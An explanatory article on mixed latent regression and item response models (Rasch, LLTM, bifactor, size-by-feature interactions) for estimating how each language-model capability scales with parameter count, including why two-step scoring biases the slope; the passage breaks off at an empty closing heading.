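# Mixed latent regression for capability-specific scaling: how model size and item difficulty relate

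## What do "ability", "difficulty" and "scaling" mean when language models take a test?

Mixed latent regression is a statistical method for estimating how much each of a language model's capabilities grows with the model's size. A language model is an AI system trained to predict text, and its size is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training. The data come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items, such as exam questions or mathematics problems. Benchmark reports usually give a single score for each model, the percentage of items it answered correctly. Mixed latent regression instead uses the individual answers to estimate both how capable each model is and how hard each item is. The tools come from psychometrics, the study of educational and psychological measurement, where researchers face the same problem whenever students sit different exams.

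### The table of answers and the Rasch model

The data form a table with a row for each language model, a column for each item, and a 1 (right) or a 0 (wrong) in each cell. A row's average is that model's accuracy, and a column's average is the share of models that got the item right. Both averages depend on which models attempted which items. A weak model can have a high average if the items are easy, and a hard item can have a high average if only strong models attempted it.

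Item response theory, a family of statistical models for such tables, replaces the two averages with two sets of unobserved quantities. Each language model has an ability θ, and each item has a difficulty b. The simplest member of the family is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960:

P(right) = σ(θ − b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A language model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of success on it. The chance is 73% if the model's ability is one unit above the difficulty, 95% if it is three units above, and 27% if it is one unit below.

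The unit here is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of success. A 73% chance means odds of about 2.7 to 1, and the logarithm of 2.7 is 1. In logits the Rasch model is a subtraction:

ln[P / (1 − P)] = θ − b

Ability and difficulty therefore lie on one line and can be compared directly. McCarthy, Yancey and colleagues (2021), in *Jump-Starting Item Parameters for Adaptive Language Tests*, placed the takers of an English test and its passages on such a line. Because b cancels in the subtraction, the gap between two language models in logits is the same on every item, while the gap in percentage points varies from item to item.

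θ summarises a language model's pattern of right and wrong answers, but none of this identifies it with a mechanism inside the model. This summary is compact. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) uses 6,612 saved versions of language models and 37,682 questions. A full table of answers would have about 249 million cells, while the Rasch model needs one number per saved version and one per question, about 44,000 in all.

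Items also differ in how well they separate the able from the less able. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination a for each item:

P(right) = σ(a(θ − b))

For a language model one unit above the item's difficulty, the chance of success is 88% if the discrimination a is 2, but only 62% if a is 0.5. An ambiguous question would tend to have low discrimination, because extra ability helps little with it. Including discrimination is more realistic, but it makes the gap between two language models vary from item to item, since the gap is now a times the difference in their abilities.

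### Why the scale has no natural zero or unit

Adding 5 to every ability θ and every difficulty b leaves θ − b unchanged, so both versions fit any set of answers equally well. Analysts therefore choose the origin by convention, commonly by setting the average difficulty or the average ability to zero.

This choice matters when the test changes. Michigan Tech's tutorial *Item Response Theory* simulates 50 people answering 20 questions, then makes the whole test easier for the same people by adding 2 logits to every combination of person and question. The tutorial fits each test separately, setting the average difficulty to zero both times. The estimated difficulties come out about the same, but the people appear to have improved. The first person's estimated ability rises from 2.07 to 3.30, and the second's from −0.30 to 0.77. Because the average difficulty was fixed, the easier test could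 only show up as higher ability. Comparing abilities across two tests requires a link between them, such as shared items or an assumption that the same people kept the same ability.

The unit is also a convention. In the two-parameter model, doubling every θ and b while halving every a leaves the probabilities unchanged. Some analysts fix the unit by setting the standard deviation of ability to 1, while the Rasch model fixes it by setting every discrimination to 1. If ability follows a straight line, θ = α + βx, where x is the logarithm of model size, then moving the origin changes only α, but rescaling ability changes the slope β in proportion. For example, a slope of 1 on a scale where abilities have a standard deviation of 2 becomes 0.5 when an analyst rescales that deviation to 1. So a claim that one capability grows twice as fast as another depends on how the analyst chose the unit for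 each.

### Scaling in training loss and scaling in accuracy

A scaling law is an empirical formula that relates a language model's performance to its size, its training data or the computation used to train it. The classic laws concern training loss. During training, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions.

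In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary and word positions. When neither data nor training time limited performance, the loss fell in proportion to N^(−0.076), where N is this parameter count. Each doubling of size therefore multiplies the loss by about 0.95, and each tenfold increase multiplies it by about 0.84, whatever the starting size. This is one reason researchers work with the logarithm of size.

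Size is only part of the story. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a 2022 report titled *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, draws on more than 400 training runs and concludes that a developer with a fixed computing budget should increase size and training tokens in equal proportion. Its 70-billion-parameter language model, Chinchilla, used the same computing budget as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher but four times the data, and it outperformed Gopher on a large range of tasks. The formula in widest use today, as Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, set it out, has a term for each ingredient:

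L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^γ

Here D is the amount of training data, E is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data, and A, B, α and γ are constants that researchers estimate. This α is an exponent, unrelated to the intercept above.

Accuracy on a benchmark behaves less regularly. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found only 18 on which performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the rest, performance was noisy, showed no trend, rose and fell, got worse, or jumped suddenly. Small changes in set-up also mattered. A commonsense quiz gave an irregular curve in one study but a clean one in another, where the number of answer choices differed, among other things.

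Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They ran 130 experiments with language models of up to 17 billion parameters and found that −ln(accuracy), after a correction for guessing on multiple-choice tests, falls as a power of training computation. When fitted to the smaller runs, the formula predicted accuracy at up to 6.7 times the computation, with an average error of about 2 percentage points over twelve benchmarks. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Krajewski and colleagues controlled the training recipe throughout and fitted separate constants for each benchmark. They also warn that a benchmark's accuracy combines the scaling of its individual examples, so the trend depends heavily on which examples it contains.

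One way around the irregularity is to predict capability from loss. Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that language models with equal loss have equal capabilities if they were trained on the same data. This condition rules out most comparisons between developers, who train on different data. The item response approach needs only the models' answers to a common set of items, which are still comparable, at least on their face.

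### Equal slopes, unequal gains

An invented example shows how accuracy changes when ability grows steadily. A model's ability is θ = −1 + x, where x is the base-10 logarithm of its size in billions of parameters. The scaling slope, the change in ability for a tenfold increase in size, is therefore 1 logit. The test has two items that follow the Rasch model, one with difficulty 0 and one with difficulty 3.

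| Model size | x | Ability θ | Chance of success, b = 0 | Chance of success, b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0 | −1 | 27% | 2% |
| 10 billion | 1 | 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 100 billion | 2 | 1 | 73% | 12% |

Over the hundredfold increase in size, the success rate rises by 46 percentage points on the first item and 10 on the second, but the growth in logits is identical. Each tenfold step multiplies the odds of success by e, about 2.7, on both items. On the second, harder item, the odds go from 1:55 to 1:20 to 1:7.4. Someone who saw only the percentages might wrongly conclude that scale helps much less with the second kind of problem.

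The reason is the shape of σ, which is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. Differentiating the Rasch formula gives the rate at which the chance of success grows with x:

dP/dx = β × P(1 − P)

The factor P(1 − P) peaks at 0.25 when P is one half. At 10 billion parameters, the item with b = 0 is at this peak and gains at a rate of 25 points per tenfold increase in size, compared with 4.5 points for the item with b = 3. A whole benchmark's accuracy grows at a rate of β times the average of P(1 − P) over its items. The slope β describes how ability grows, and the average depends on how difficult the items are relative to that ability, but an accuracy curve shows only the product of the two.

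A benchmark's builders can therefore change its apparent scaling by changing the mix of item difficulties, even if the language models stay the same. If 90% of the items have difficulty 0 and the rest have difficulty 3, average accuracy in the example rises from 24% to 67%. With the proportions reversed, it rises from 4% to 18%.

Accuracy also rises less on very easy items. On an item with b = −3, it starts at 88% and ends at 98%. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) reports this effect in real data. Average scores on the study's 20 benchmarks flattened for the most powerful language models, partly because accuracy cannot pass 100% and partly because some questions are obscure or have a wrong answer key. Separate curves for 18 abilities still showed clear trends.

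The example also explains some of the sudden jumps in accuracy. If its straight line continued, accuracy on the hard item would reach 27% at a trillion parameters and 50% at ten trillion. A researcher with data only from models of up to 10 billion parameters would see almost no improvement, so the later rise would look like a breakthrough. Tasks on which larger language models do worse are evidence against this simple picture, because a Rasch curve with a positive slope never falls.

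Truong and colleagues observed that ability rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training computation. This gives the straight line some support, though computation combines model size with the amount of data. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* found that gains in ability taper off beyond a certain size, so a single slope is best read as an average over the range of sizes in the data.

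### Several capabilities behind one average

Now suppose that a language model has two abilities, knowledge and reasoning, instead of one. Both are −1 at 1 billion parameters, but with each tenfold increase in size, knowledge grows by 0.5 logits and reasoning by 1.5. If each ability has its own benchmark of items with difficulty b = 0, then as the model grows from 1 billion to 10 billion to 100 billion parameters, knowledge accuracy goes from 27% to 38% to 50% and reasoning accuracy from 27% to 62% to 88%. Their average goes from 27% to 50% to 69%, which is nearly the curve of a single ability with a slope of 1. Nobody could recover the threefold difference between the two slopes from that average.

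Reporting the benchmarks separately helps, but item difficulty can still distort the comparison. If the reasoning benchmark instead has items with b = 3 and the knowledge benchmark stays the same, reasoning accuracy rises from 2% to 27%, a gain of 25 points. Knowledge accuracy gains 23 points, so the two capabilities appear to scale alike.

Published results can be misread in this way. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that knowledge scores rise more consistently with parameter count than reasoning scores do. It presents the pattern as descriptive, because architecture, training data and tuning change along with size. The scores are averages of raw performance, so we can't tell from them whether reasoning ability itself grows less steadily or the reasoning items lie at difficulties where added ability changes few answers.

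But it is fairly well established that different kinds of performance can grow at different rates. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 language models and compared their loss across groups of test material. Loss avoids the ceiling and floor of accuracy. With one of their three training collections, the humanities lagged science and engineering subjects by 29% at the smallest computing budget and by less than 5% at a budget a hundred times larger. In written English, the gap to American English narrowed for Canadian English and widened for Nigerian and Sri Lankan English, though an overall average would have shown only steady improvement.

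*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same measure of size as x here, adds that one total score may combine general capability with peculiarities of a benchmark, redundant items and artefacts of the evaluation, in unknown proportions. It addresses this with latent regression, which estimates the line from size to ability together with the response model. As in the example, the aim is to estimate the scaling slope of each capability and separate it from the difficulty of the items that happen to measure it.

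## How do explanatory item response models relate model size to item difficulty?

The Rasch model describes a table of answers without explaining why one language model is more able than another or one item is harder than another. Explanatory item response models explain these differences by regressing ability, difficulty or both on predictors. *Descriptive and explanatory item response models*, Wilson and De Boeck's chapter in a 2004 book they edited, sorts item response models into four types according to whether there are predictors for the test-takers, the items, both or neither. Below, the subscript p stands for a test-taker, here a language model, and i for an item.

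| Response model | Wilson and De Boeck's label | Ability θₚ | Difficulty bᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasch model | doubly descriptive | varies freely | one free number per item |
| Latent regression | person explanatory | depends on features of the test-taker | one free number per item |
| Linear logistic test model (LLTM) | item explanatory | varies freely | depends on features of the item |
| Latent regression LLTM | doubly explanatory | depends on features of the test-taker | depends on features of the item |

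### One regression with a row for every answer

All four are logistic regressions, the standard tool for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Suppose 100 language models answer 1,000 items, and an analyst stacks the answers into 100,000 rows. The outcome in each row is 1 or 0. Every item has its own column, which holds a 1 in the rows for that item and a 0 elsewhere. The coefficient on that column, with its sign reversed, is the item's difficulty. The intercept is the ability, and it differs from one language model to the next. With logit(P) as shorthand for ln[P / (1 − P)], this is the Rasch model again:

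logit(P) = θₚ − bᵢ

Wilson and De Boeck treat the intercept as a random effect. The analyst assumes that the 100 abilities come from a normal distribution and estimates its variance, rather than estimating each ability separately. The difficulties here are fixed effects, meaning that each is an unknown constant with no assumed distribution. A regression with both random and fixed effects is called a mixed regression, hence the "mixed" in "mixed latent regression".

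### Size as a predictor of ability

Latent regression puts a line in place of the free ability:

θₚ = α + βxₚ + εₚ

As before, x is the base-10 logarithm of size in billions of parameters. The intercept α is the average ability at 1 billion parameters, where x is zero, and β is the scaling slope. The remainder εₚ is the distance between a language model's ability and the average for its size. Substituting the line into the Rasch model gives

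logit(P) = α + βxₚ + εₚ − bᵢ

The regression is "latent" because its outcome, θ, is unobserved. The analyst again has to fix the origin, for instance by setting α to zero. An average 1-billion-parameter language model then has an even chance of getting an item with a difficulty of 0 right.

The remainder ε matters as much as the slope β. Suppose β is 1 and ε has a standard deviation of 0.5. A language model ten times larger than another is then one logit higher in ability on average, but in about 8% of such pairs the smaller model has higher ability. With the same slope and a standard deviation of 2, the smaller model would have higher ability in more than a third of pairs.

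A slope can be well established and still explain little of the variance, as in Wilson and De Boeck's own example. In it, 316 students answered 24 items about whether they would curse, scold or shout in frustrating situations. "Ability" here means a tendency towards verbal aggression. A one-point rise on a separate anger questionnaire went with a rise of 0.057 logits in this tendency (standard error 0.016), but anger accounted for only about 4% of the variance between students.

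Leaving ε out would also make the slope look far more certain than it is. Each language model has the same size in all 1,000 of its rows, so the evidence about the effect of size comes from only 100 language models. Without ε, the regression would treat all 100,000 answers as independent evidence.

The normality assumption now applies only to ε. This suits language models, whose abilities may cluster because their sizes cluster around a few popular values. Wilson and De Boeck make the same point about gender: if men and women differ on average, a separate normal curve for each group may fit where a single curve for everyone cannot.

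### Item features as predictors of difficulty

On the other side of the table, Gerhard Fischer's linear logistic test model of 1973 replaces the free difficulties with a weighted sum of item features:

bᵢ = δ₀ + δ₁qᵢ₁ + δ₂qᵢ₂ + …

Here qᵢ₁ is the item's value on the first feature. It might be 1 if the item takes several steps to solve and 0 if it takes one, or a count, such as the number of answer options. The weight δ₁ is the number of logits that one unit of the feature adds to difficulty, and δ₀ is the difficulty of an item whose features are all zero. The model therefore estimates a handful of weights instead of, say, a thousand separate difficulties.

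One of the student items reads "A bus fails to stop for me. I would want to scold." Its predicted difficulty starts from a baseline of 0.31. It drops by 1.03 because someone else is to blame for the situation, which makes aggression more likely. Scolding adds 0.02. Wanting to do something, as opposed to doing it, is the reference level and adds nothing, so the total is −0.70. The Rasch model, which estimates each item's difficulty separately, gives −0.57.

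Researchers now do something similar with benchmark items. In *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026) estimated Rasch difficulties from the answers of up to 5,000 language models, then looked for features that separate hard items from easy ones. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, items that feed intermediate results into later calculations were about 1.5 logits harder than the rest (95% interval 1.04 to 1.96), which divides the odds of success by about 4.5. Unlike an LLTM weight, this difference does not hold the items' other features constant. The features can also come from a theory of the subject. In *The Computational Assessment Stack*, von Davier (2026) proposes deriving item parameters from an item's position in a machine-readable map of the skills a test covers, and places the idea in the line of work that began with Fischer.

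With predictors on both sides, the equation becomes

logit(P) = α + βxₚ + εₚ − (δ₀ + δ₁qᵢ₁ + δ₂qᵢ₂ + …)

To fix the origin, the analyst sets either α or δ₀ to zero. In this version, offsetting a feature that makes items harder takes the same proportional increase in size for every model, because the equation has no interaction between size and item features. If the slope is 1 logit per tenfold increase in size and a feature adds 0.8 logits of difficulty, a model must be 10^0.8, or about 6.3, times larger to offset the feature. A typical 6.3-billion-parameter language model would then do as well on items with the feature as a typical 1-billion-parameter model does on items without it.

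### Why difficulty needs a remainder of its own

Fischer's equation has no error term, so two items with the same features must have exactly the same difficulty. That is almost never true. In the student data the predicted difficulties correlated 0.94 with the Rasch difficulties, which is very high, and the LLTM still fitted the answers significantly worse than the Rasch model did. Janssen, Schepers and Peres (2004), in *Models with item and item group predictors*, add a residual uᵢ to the prediction:

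bᵢ = δ₀ + δ₁qᵢ₁ + δ₂qᵢ₂ + … + uᵢ

The residual is the part of an item's difficulty that its features do not explain, and like ε it follows a normal distribution around zero. Kim and Wilson (2019), in *Polytomous Item Explanatory IRT Models with Random Item Effects*, justify the residual on the same grounds as the error term in an ordinary regression. The response model now has random effects for both test-takers and items. Statisticians call these effects crossed because each test-taker answers many items and many test-takers answer each item.

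Including the residual can make an estimated effect less certain, which changes what an analyst may conclude. In *Random Item IRT Models*, De Boeck (2008) fitted the model to the student data with and without the residual. Including it hardly changed the estimated difference in difficulty between doing something aggressive and only wanting to, which went from 0.68 to 0.71 logits, but raised the standard error from 0.06 to 0.15. The standard error rose because the residual accounts for chance differences between the "doing" and "wanting" items. There were 12 items of each kind, and De Boeck estimated the residual variance at 0.16, so these chance differences contribute a standard error of about √(0.16/12 + 0.16/12) = 0.16, close to the 0.15 he found.

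Adding items would reduce this uncertainty, but adding students would not. Similarly, testing even ten thousand language models cannot make up for a benchmark having only a dozen reasoning items if the claim is about reasoning items in general. The features in the student data were also unusually good, explaining 87.5% of the variance in difficulty. De Boeck warns that with weaker features, an effect could look significant in the plain LLTM but not once the residual is added.

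He also documents that adding or removing terms can change the size of the other effects. The unexplained variation in single answers sets the unit of the logit scale, so when a response model omits a term that affects the answers, the remaining effects shrink. Two response models with different terms may therefore give different slopes for the same answers, so it is safest to compare slopes within one response model.

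### Language models with a common origin

So far the equation treats language models as unrelated, apart from their size. On a public leaderboard they are anything but. As Hardy and colleagues point out, many entries are further-trained, merged or compressed versions of a small number of base models. Their remedy is another random effect, shared by all entries from the same contributor:

θₚ = α + βxₚ + cₛ + εₚ

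The subscript s identifies the contributor, and cₛ is the amount by which that contributor's language models tend to fall above or below the average for their size. The same term can stand for a model family, meaning language models derived from the same base model.

Suppose that c and ε each have a variance of 0.5 and that one contributor submits twenty language models of the same size. If the models were unrelated, their average ability would have a variance of 1/20, or 0.05. Because they share one value of c, the variance is 0.5 + 0.5/20 = 0.525. The twenty models therefore carry about as much information on the effect of size as two unrelated models, whose average would have a variance of 0.5. A regression without c would treat them as twenty unrelated models, and a prolific contributor could pull the slope towards its own results.

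The term also makes comparisons between models of different sizes from the same contributor relatively more informative about β, because the contributor's value of c cancels out of the differences between them. But the regression assumes that c is unrelated to size. If the contributors with the best training data also build the largest language models, the estimated slope can still include part of their advantage.

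Hardy and colleagues add further predictors for how each language model was tuned, such as whether it is a chat model, so β compares language models that differ in size but had the same kind of tuning. They also specify a version in which each contributor has its own slope for model size, β + vₛ, where vₛ is a random effect and β is the average slope across contributors.

### A slope for every capability

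A single ability can have only one scaling slope (or one per contributor). To let capabilities grow at different rates, the analyst can give each language model several abilities, numbered k = 1, 2 and so on, and each ability its own line:

θₚₖ = αₖ + βₖxₚ + cₛₖ + εₚₖ

Each item depends on the ability it tests, such as knowledge or reasoning. The single slope relating model size to ability becomes a list with one slope per ability, (β₁, β₂, …), which Hardy and colleagues call a scaling vector. Cho, Athay and Preacher (2013) had earlier developed a family of explanatory response models with several abilities for multidimensional tests that people take repeatedly.

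The remainders εₚ₁ and εₚ₂ can differ, but they can also be correlated. A positive correlation means that language models with more knowledge than others of the same size also tend to be better at reasoning. This correlation is separate from the slopes, so two abilities can both grow steeply with size and still be unrelated among language models of equal size.

### The bifactor version

When every ability rises with size and the remainders are correlated too, much of the list may repeat the same information. Hardy and colleagues therefore use a bifactor model, in which each item depends on a general factor that all items share and on one specific factor that belongs to its benchmark:

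logit(P) = aᵢ₀θₚ₀ + aᵢₖθₚₖ − dᵢ

Here θₚ₀ is the general factor and θₚₖ is the specific factor for the item's benchmark. The discriminations aᵢ₀ and aᵢₖ set how strongly the item depends on each factor. The last term serves as the difficulty, but Hardy and colleagues subtract it after multiplying the factors by their discriminations, so it is in logits of success and is not a position on the ability scale. They write this term as b, but here it is d to distinguish it from a difficulty on the ability scale. Each factor has its own regression on model size, with slopes β₀ and βₖ.

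For an item in benchmark k, a tenfold increase in size raises the logit of success by

aᵢ₀β₀ + aᵢₖβₖ

The slope on the specific factor is the growth beyond what the general factor predicts. Suppose an item has aᵢ₀ = 1 and aᵢₖ = 0.8, and the general slope is 1. If the specific slope is zero, the item gains 1 logit for every tenfold increase in model size. If the specific slope is −0.5, it gains 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 logits. A negative slope on a specific factor for reasoning would therefore be compatible with steady improvement on every reasoning item, as long as the improvement was smaller than general ability predicts. In the version with separate abilities and no general factor, the same items would have a positive slope of 0.6, so a reader comparing the two slopes might mistakenly think they conflicted.

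The items can separate growth in the general factor from growth in the specific factors only to the extent that, within a benchmark, some items depend relatively more on the general factor than others do. If all discriminations equalled 1, a general slope of 1 with specific slopes of 0 would predict the same answers on every benchmark as a general slope of 0.5 with specific slopes of 0.5. A small specific slope therefore reflects one way of dividing the growth, and that division depends on well-estimated discriminations.

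### Letting a feature change the slope

There is another way to make scaling specific to a capability, and it needs only one ability. The analyst keeps the doubly explanatory equation and adds an interaction, a predictor formed by multiplying size by an item feature. De Boeck and Wilson (2018), in *Explanatory Response Models*, list three kinds of property that can explain a response, namely properties of persons, of items, and of pairs of a person and an item. The product of size and a feature belongs to a pair, because it takes both a language model and an item to compute it. With a single feature q, equal to 1 for reasoning items and 0 for recall items, and with δ₀ set to zero, the equation is

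logit(P) = α + βxₚ + εₚ − δqᵢ − uᵢ + γxₚqᵢ

The slope is β for recall items, because the last term is zero, and β + γ for reasoning items. The gap between typical items of the two kinds is δ − γx logits, so it depends on model size unless γ is zero.

Suppose recall items have a slope of 1.0, and reasoning items have a slope of 0.6 and are 0.8 logits harder at 1 billion parameters. Then β = 1.0, δ = 0.8 and γ = −0.4. Let α be 0, so that an average 1-billion-parameter language model has an even chance of answering a typical recall item correctly. The following invented figures are for language models that are average for their size and items that are typical of their kind.

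| Model size | Recall, logit | Reasoning, logit | Gap in logits | Chance on recall | Chance on reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 | 50% | 31% |
| 10 billion | 1.0 | −0.2 | 1.2 | 73% | 45% |
| 100 billion | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 88% | 60% |

The gap between recall and reasoning doubles from 0.8 to 1.6 logits as model size grows from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters. The odds of success on recall are 2.2 times the odds on reasoning at the smaller size and 5 times at the larger.

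The difference in slopes again doesn't show in percentages, because both kinds of item gain 15 points from 10 to 100 billion parameters. If the lines continued to a trillion parameters, the gap would shrink from 28 points to 22 and reasoning would appear to be catching up, although the gap in logits would have grown to 2.0.

When an interaction is present, the coefficient δ gives the gap only where x is zero. If the analyst measured size in single parameters instead of billions, x would be 9 for a 1-billion-parameter language model, and δ would change from 0.8 to −2.8. The new value would be the gap for an imaginary language model with one parameter, not evidence that reasoning items are much easier than recall items. γ and the predictions for real language models would not change.

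Individual reasoning items will differ in how fast they become easier as model size increases, just as they differ in difficulty. A careful analyst adds a random slope for each item, for the same reason that Janssen, Schepers and Peres added a residual to difficulty. Without these slopes, the estimate of the interaction γ may look precise even when it depends on a few unusual items.

The interaction can equally go into the equation for difficulty. De Boeck writes the difficulty of an item for one group of people as its difficulty for a reference group plus a shift. If size takes the place of group membership, the difficulty of an item becomes

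bᵢ = δqᵢ + uᵢ − γxₚqᵢ

In the example, reasoning items grow harder relative to recall items by 0.4 logits with each tenfold increase in model size. Psychometricians call such a shift differential item functioning. In tests of people, they often treat it as a fault in the item, since two people of equal ability no longer have equal chances of answering correctly. With language models, the shift is a measurement flaw if it occurs because small models have trouble with an awkward answer format, but if the item feature involved is reasoning, the shift may be what the researcher wants to study.

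### Interaction or separate abilities?

Separate abilities with slopes of 1.0 and 0.6 would produce the same table of averages as the interaction. A single ability with a slope of 1.0 would also produce it if the reasoning items had a discrimination of 0.6, because ability would then have less effect on performance on those items. The three explanations make different predictions for language models that are unusually good or bad for their size.

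For example, a 10-billion-parameter language model that is 1 logit above the average for its size has an 88% chance on a typical recall item in all three cases. With the interaction, its whole advantage also applies to reasoning, and its chance on a typical reasoning item is 69%. With the lower discrimination, only 0.6 of a logit applies, which gives 60%. If reasoning is a separate ability, and the part of it that size doesn't predict is unrelated to the same part of recall, the best guess is that the model's reasoning is average for its size, which gives 45%.

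The interaction is in effect a special case of separate abilities in which the remainders are identical. It needs fewer parameters, since it adds one coefficient per feature, while a new ability needs a slope, a variance, and correlations with all the other abilities. It can also handle features that vary by degree or span several benchmarks, such as the number of steps in a solution. But it assumes that language models of the same size have the same profile, apart from a shift up or down, and a language model trained heavily on mathematics would violate that assumption. Separate abilities are therefore safer when such specialists are common, as they are on public leaderboards. The analyst can still add an interaction within one ability to find out which of its items gain most from size.

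## How is the regression fitted, and why not score the language models first?

The outcome in a latent regression is ability, which can't be observed directly. Mixed latent regression estimates ability from the language models' answers and relates it to model size in a single step. The alternative is to estimate each language model's ability first, then regress those estimates on model size with ordinary software. Whether the two approaches give different slopes depends on the kind of ability estimate used in the two-step approach.

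### What error and shrinkage do to the slope

In an invented set of 100 language models, ability is θ = −1 + x + ε, where x is log size and ε is the remainder, so the true scaling slope is 1. Log size has a mean of 1 (10 billion parameters) and a standard deviation of 0.8, and the remainder has a standard deviation of 0.6. The variance of ability is therefore 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.

A finite test measures each ability with some error m, so the estimate is

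θ̂ₚ = α + βxₚ + εₚ + mₚ

The slope of a simple regression is the covariance of outcome and predictor divided by the variance of the predictor. If ε and m are unrelated to size, they add nothing to the covariance:

slope = Cov(θ̂, x) / Var(x) = β Var(x) / Var(x) = β

Random error in the outcome therefore leaves the slope correct on average but makes it less precise. (Random error in the predictor would bias it towards zero, but here the predictor is size.) If m has a variance of 0.67, the standard error of the slope rises from √(0.36 / (100 × 0.64)) = 0.075 to √((0.36 + 0.67) / (100 × 0.64)) = 0.127.

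Many scoring programs, however, report a different estimate. They assume that every language model comes from the same normal distribution and report the mean or the peak of the abilities that remain plausible given its answers. This estimate is approximately

μ + ρ(θ̂ₚ − μ)

Here μ is the common mean and ρ is the reliability, the share of the variance in θ̂ that comes from real differences in ability. In the example ρ is 1 / (1 + 0.67) = 0.6, so a language model that scores 2 units above average gets an estimate 1.2 units above average. This makes sense for individual scores, because extreme results are usually due partly to luck. But shrinkage multiplies every difference by 0.6, including the difference between small and large models, so the slope falls from 1.0 to 0.6.

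The bias disappears if the estimates shrink towards the value that size predicts:

α + βxₚ + ρₓ(θ̂ₚ − α − βxₚ)

Now only the distance from the line shrinks. That distance averages zero at every size, so the slope remains β. The factor ρₓ is the reliability among language models of equal size, which is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.67) = 0.35.

| Outcome in the second-step regression | Expected slope | Standard error reported |
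|---|---|---|
| True abilities | 1.0 | 0.075 |
| Unshrunk estimates | 1.0 | 0.127 |
| Estimates shrunk towards the common mean | 0.6 | 0.076 |
| Estimates shrunk towards the size line | 1.0 | 0.044 |

Shrinking towards the common mean is the most misleading choice because the slope looks precise, yet its 95% interval, 0.45 to 0.75, excludes the true slope. Shrinking towards the size line gives the right slope, but the reported standard error is about a third of what it should be because shrinkage has removed much of the scatter. This method also requires knowing α and β in advance. A one-step fit estimates the line together with all the other parameters and takes the standard error from the whole fit. Large education surveys handle the missing scatter with random draws called plausible values.

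Ranking language models by abilities shrunk towards the size line would be unfair. If a 1-billion-parameter model and a 100-billion-parameter model gave identical answers, both with θ̂ = 0.5, their shrunken abilities would differ, at −0.47 and 0.82, purely because of their sizes.

Hardy and colleagues give a more general result. They write a benchmark score as λₖθₚₖ plus noise that averages zero, and show that regressing the score on size gives a slope of λₖβₖ instead of βₖ. They describe this as a correction for measurement error, but the noise drops out of their derivation and all the distortion comes from the multiplier λₖ. Shrinkage towards a common mean is the case where λₖ equals the test's reliability. This shrinkage is especially harmful when comparing capabilities. If two abilities both had a slope of 1 but their tests had reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, their slopes would appear to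 be 0.9 and 0.6.

### When two steps are good enough

Reliability rises quickly with the number of items. In the Rasch model, the error variance of an ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the sum of P(1 − P) over the items. If P(1 − P) averages 0.15 and ability has a variance of 1, then 10 items give a reliability of 0.6, 100 items give 0.94 and 1,000 items give 0.99. With several hundred suitable items per ability, even shrunken estimates reduce the slope only slightly.

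On longer tests, the errors in ability estimates also come closer to a normal distribution centered on zero. *Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026) simulated 100,000 sets of answers for each test-taker, starting with a 12-item test and lengthening it by repeating the items. When the most plausible ability was used as the estimate, the errors on short tests were far from normal and did not average zero, but both problems faded as the test got longer.

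In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) in effect used a two-step approach. They estimated the abilities of 140 language models from 500 mathematics problems, then compared the estimates across three size groups and found them consistent with established scaling laws. This approach is reasonable with 500 items. It also lets an analyst check whether the relationship between size and ability is curved before fitting a straight line, and it prevents a badly chosen line from distorting the item difficulties.

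Scoring the language models first and then fitting the regression works less well when the items are too hard. A hundred items on which a language model has a 2% chance of success carry about as much information as 13 of the items above. A language model that gets every item wrong has no finite unshrunk estimate, and dropping such models would remove mainly small ones and distort the slope. The specific factors in a bifactor model can also be poorly estimated, because they rely on the information left over after the general factor is accounted for. The regression step still needs the contributor effects, whichever estimates the analyst uses.

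### Averaging over ability

A one-step fit does not assign each language model a single ability. It averages over all the abilities the model might have, giving more weight to those that are typical for its size. The resulting quantity is the marginal likelihood. For one language model it is

Lₚ = ∫ [ ∏ᵢ Pₚᵢ^yₚᵢ (1 − Pₚᵢ)^(1 − yₚᵢ) ] f(θ; α + βxₚ, σ²) dθ

The answer yₚᵢ is 1 or 0, and Pₚᵢ is the chance of success at ability θ. The product in brackets is the probability of all the answers at that ability, assuming local independence (answers to different items are unrelated once ability is given). The function f is a normal curve centred on the ability predicted from size, and σ² is the variance of ε. Fitting the regression means fixing the origin of the scale, then finding the difficulties, α, β and σ² that maximise the product of all the Lₚ. When several language models share a contributor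 effect, the integral must cover that effect and all their abilities jointly.

The main alternative is joint maximum likelihood, which treats each model's ability as another unknown constant. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) rejects it because of the incidental parameters problem, which Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott described in 1948. Each additional language model adds another unknown ability, so the estimated difficulties need not approach their true values no matter how many models are tested. In the Rasch model with k items, joint estimation inflates differences in difficulty by a factor of roughly k / (k − 1). The differences double with 2 items but grow by only 0.1% with 1,000, so the problem matters much less for a long benchmark than for a short test.

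### Four ways to compute the integral

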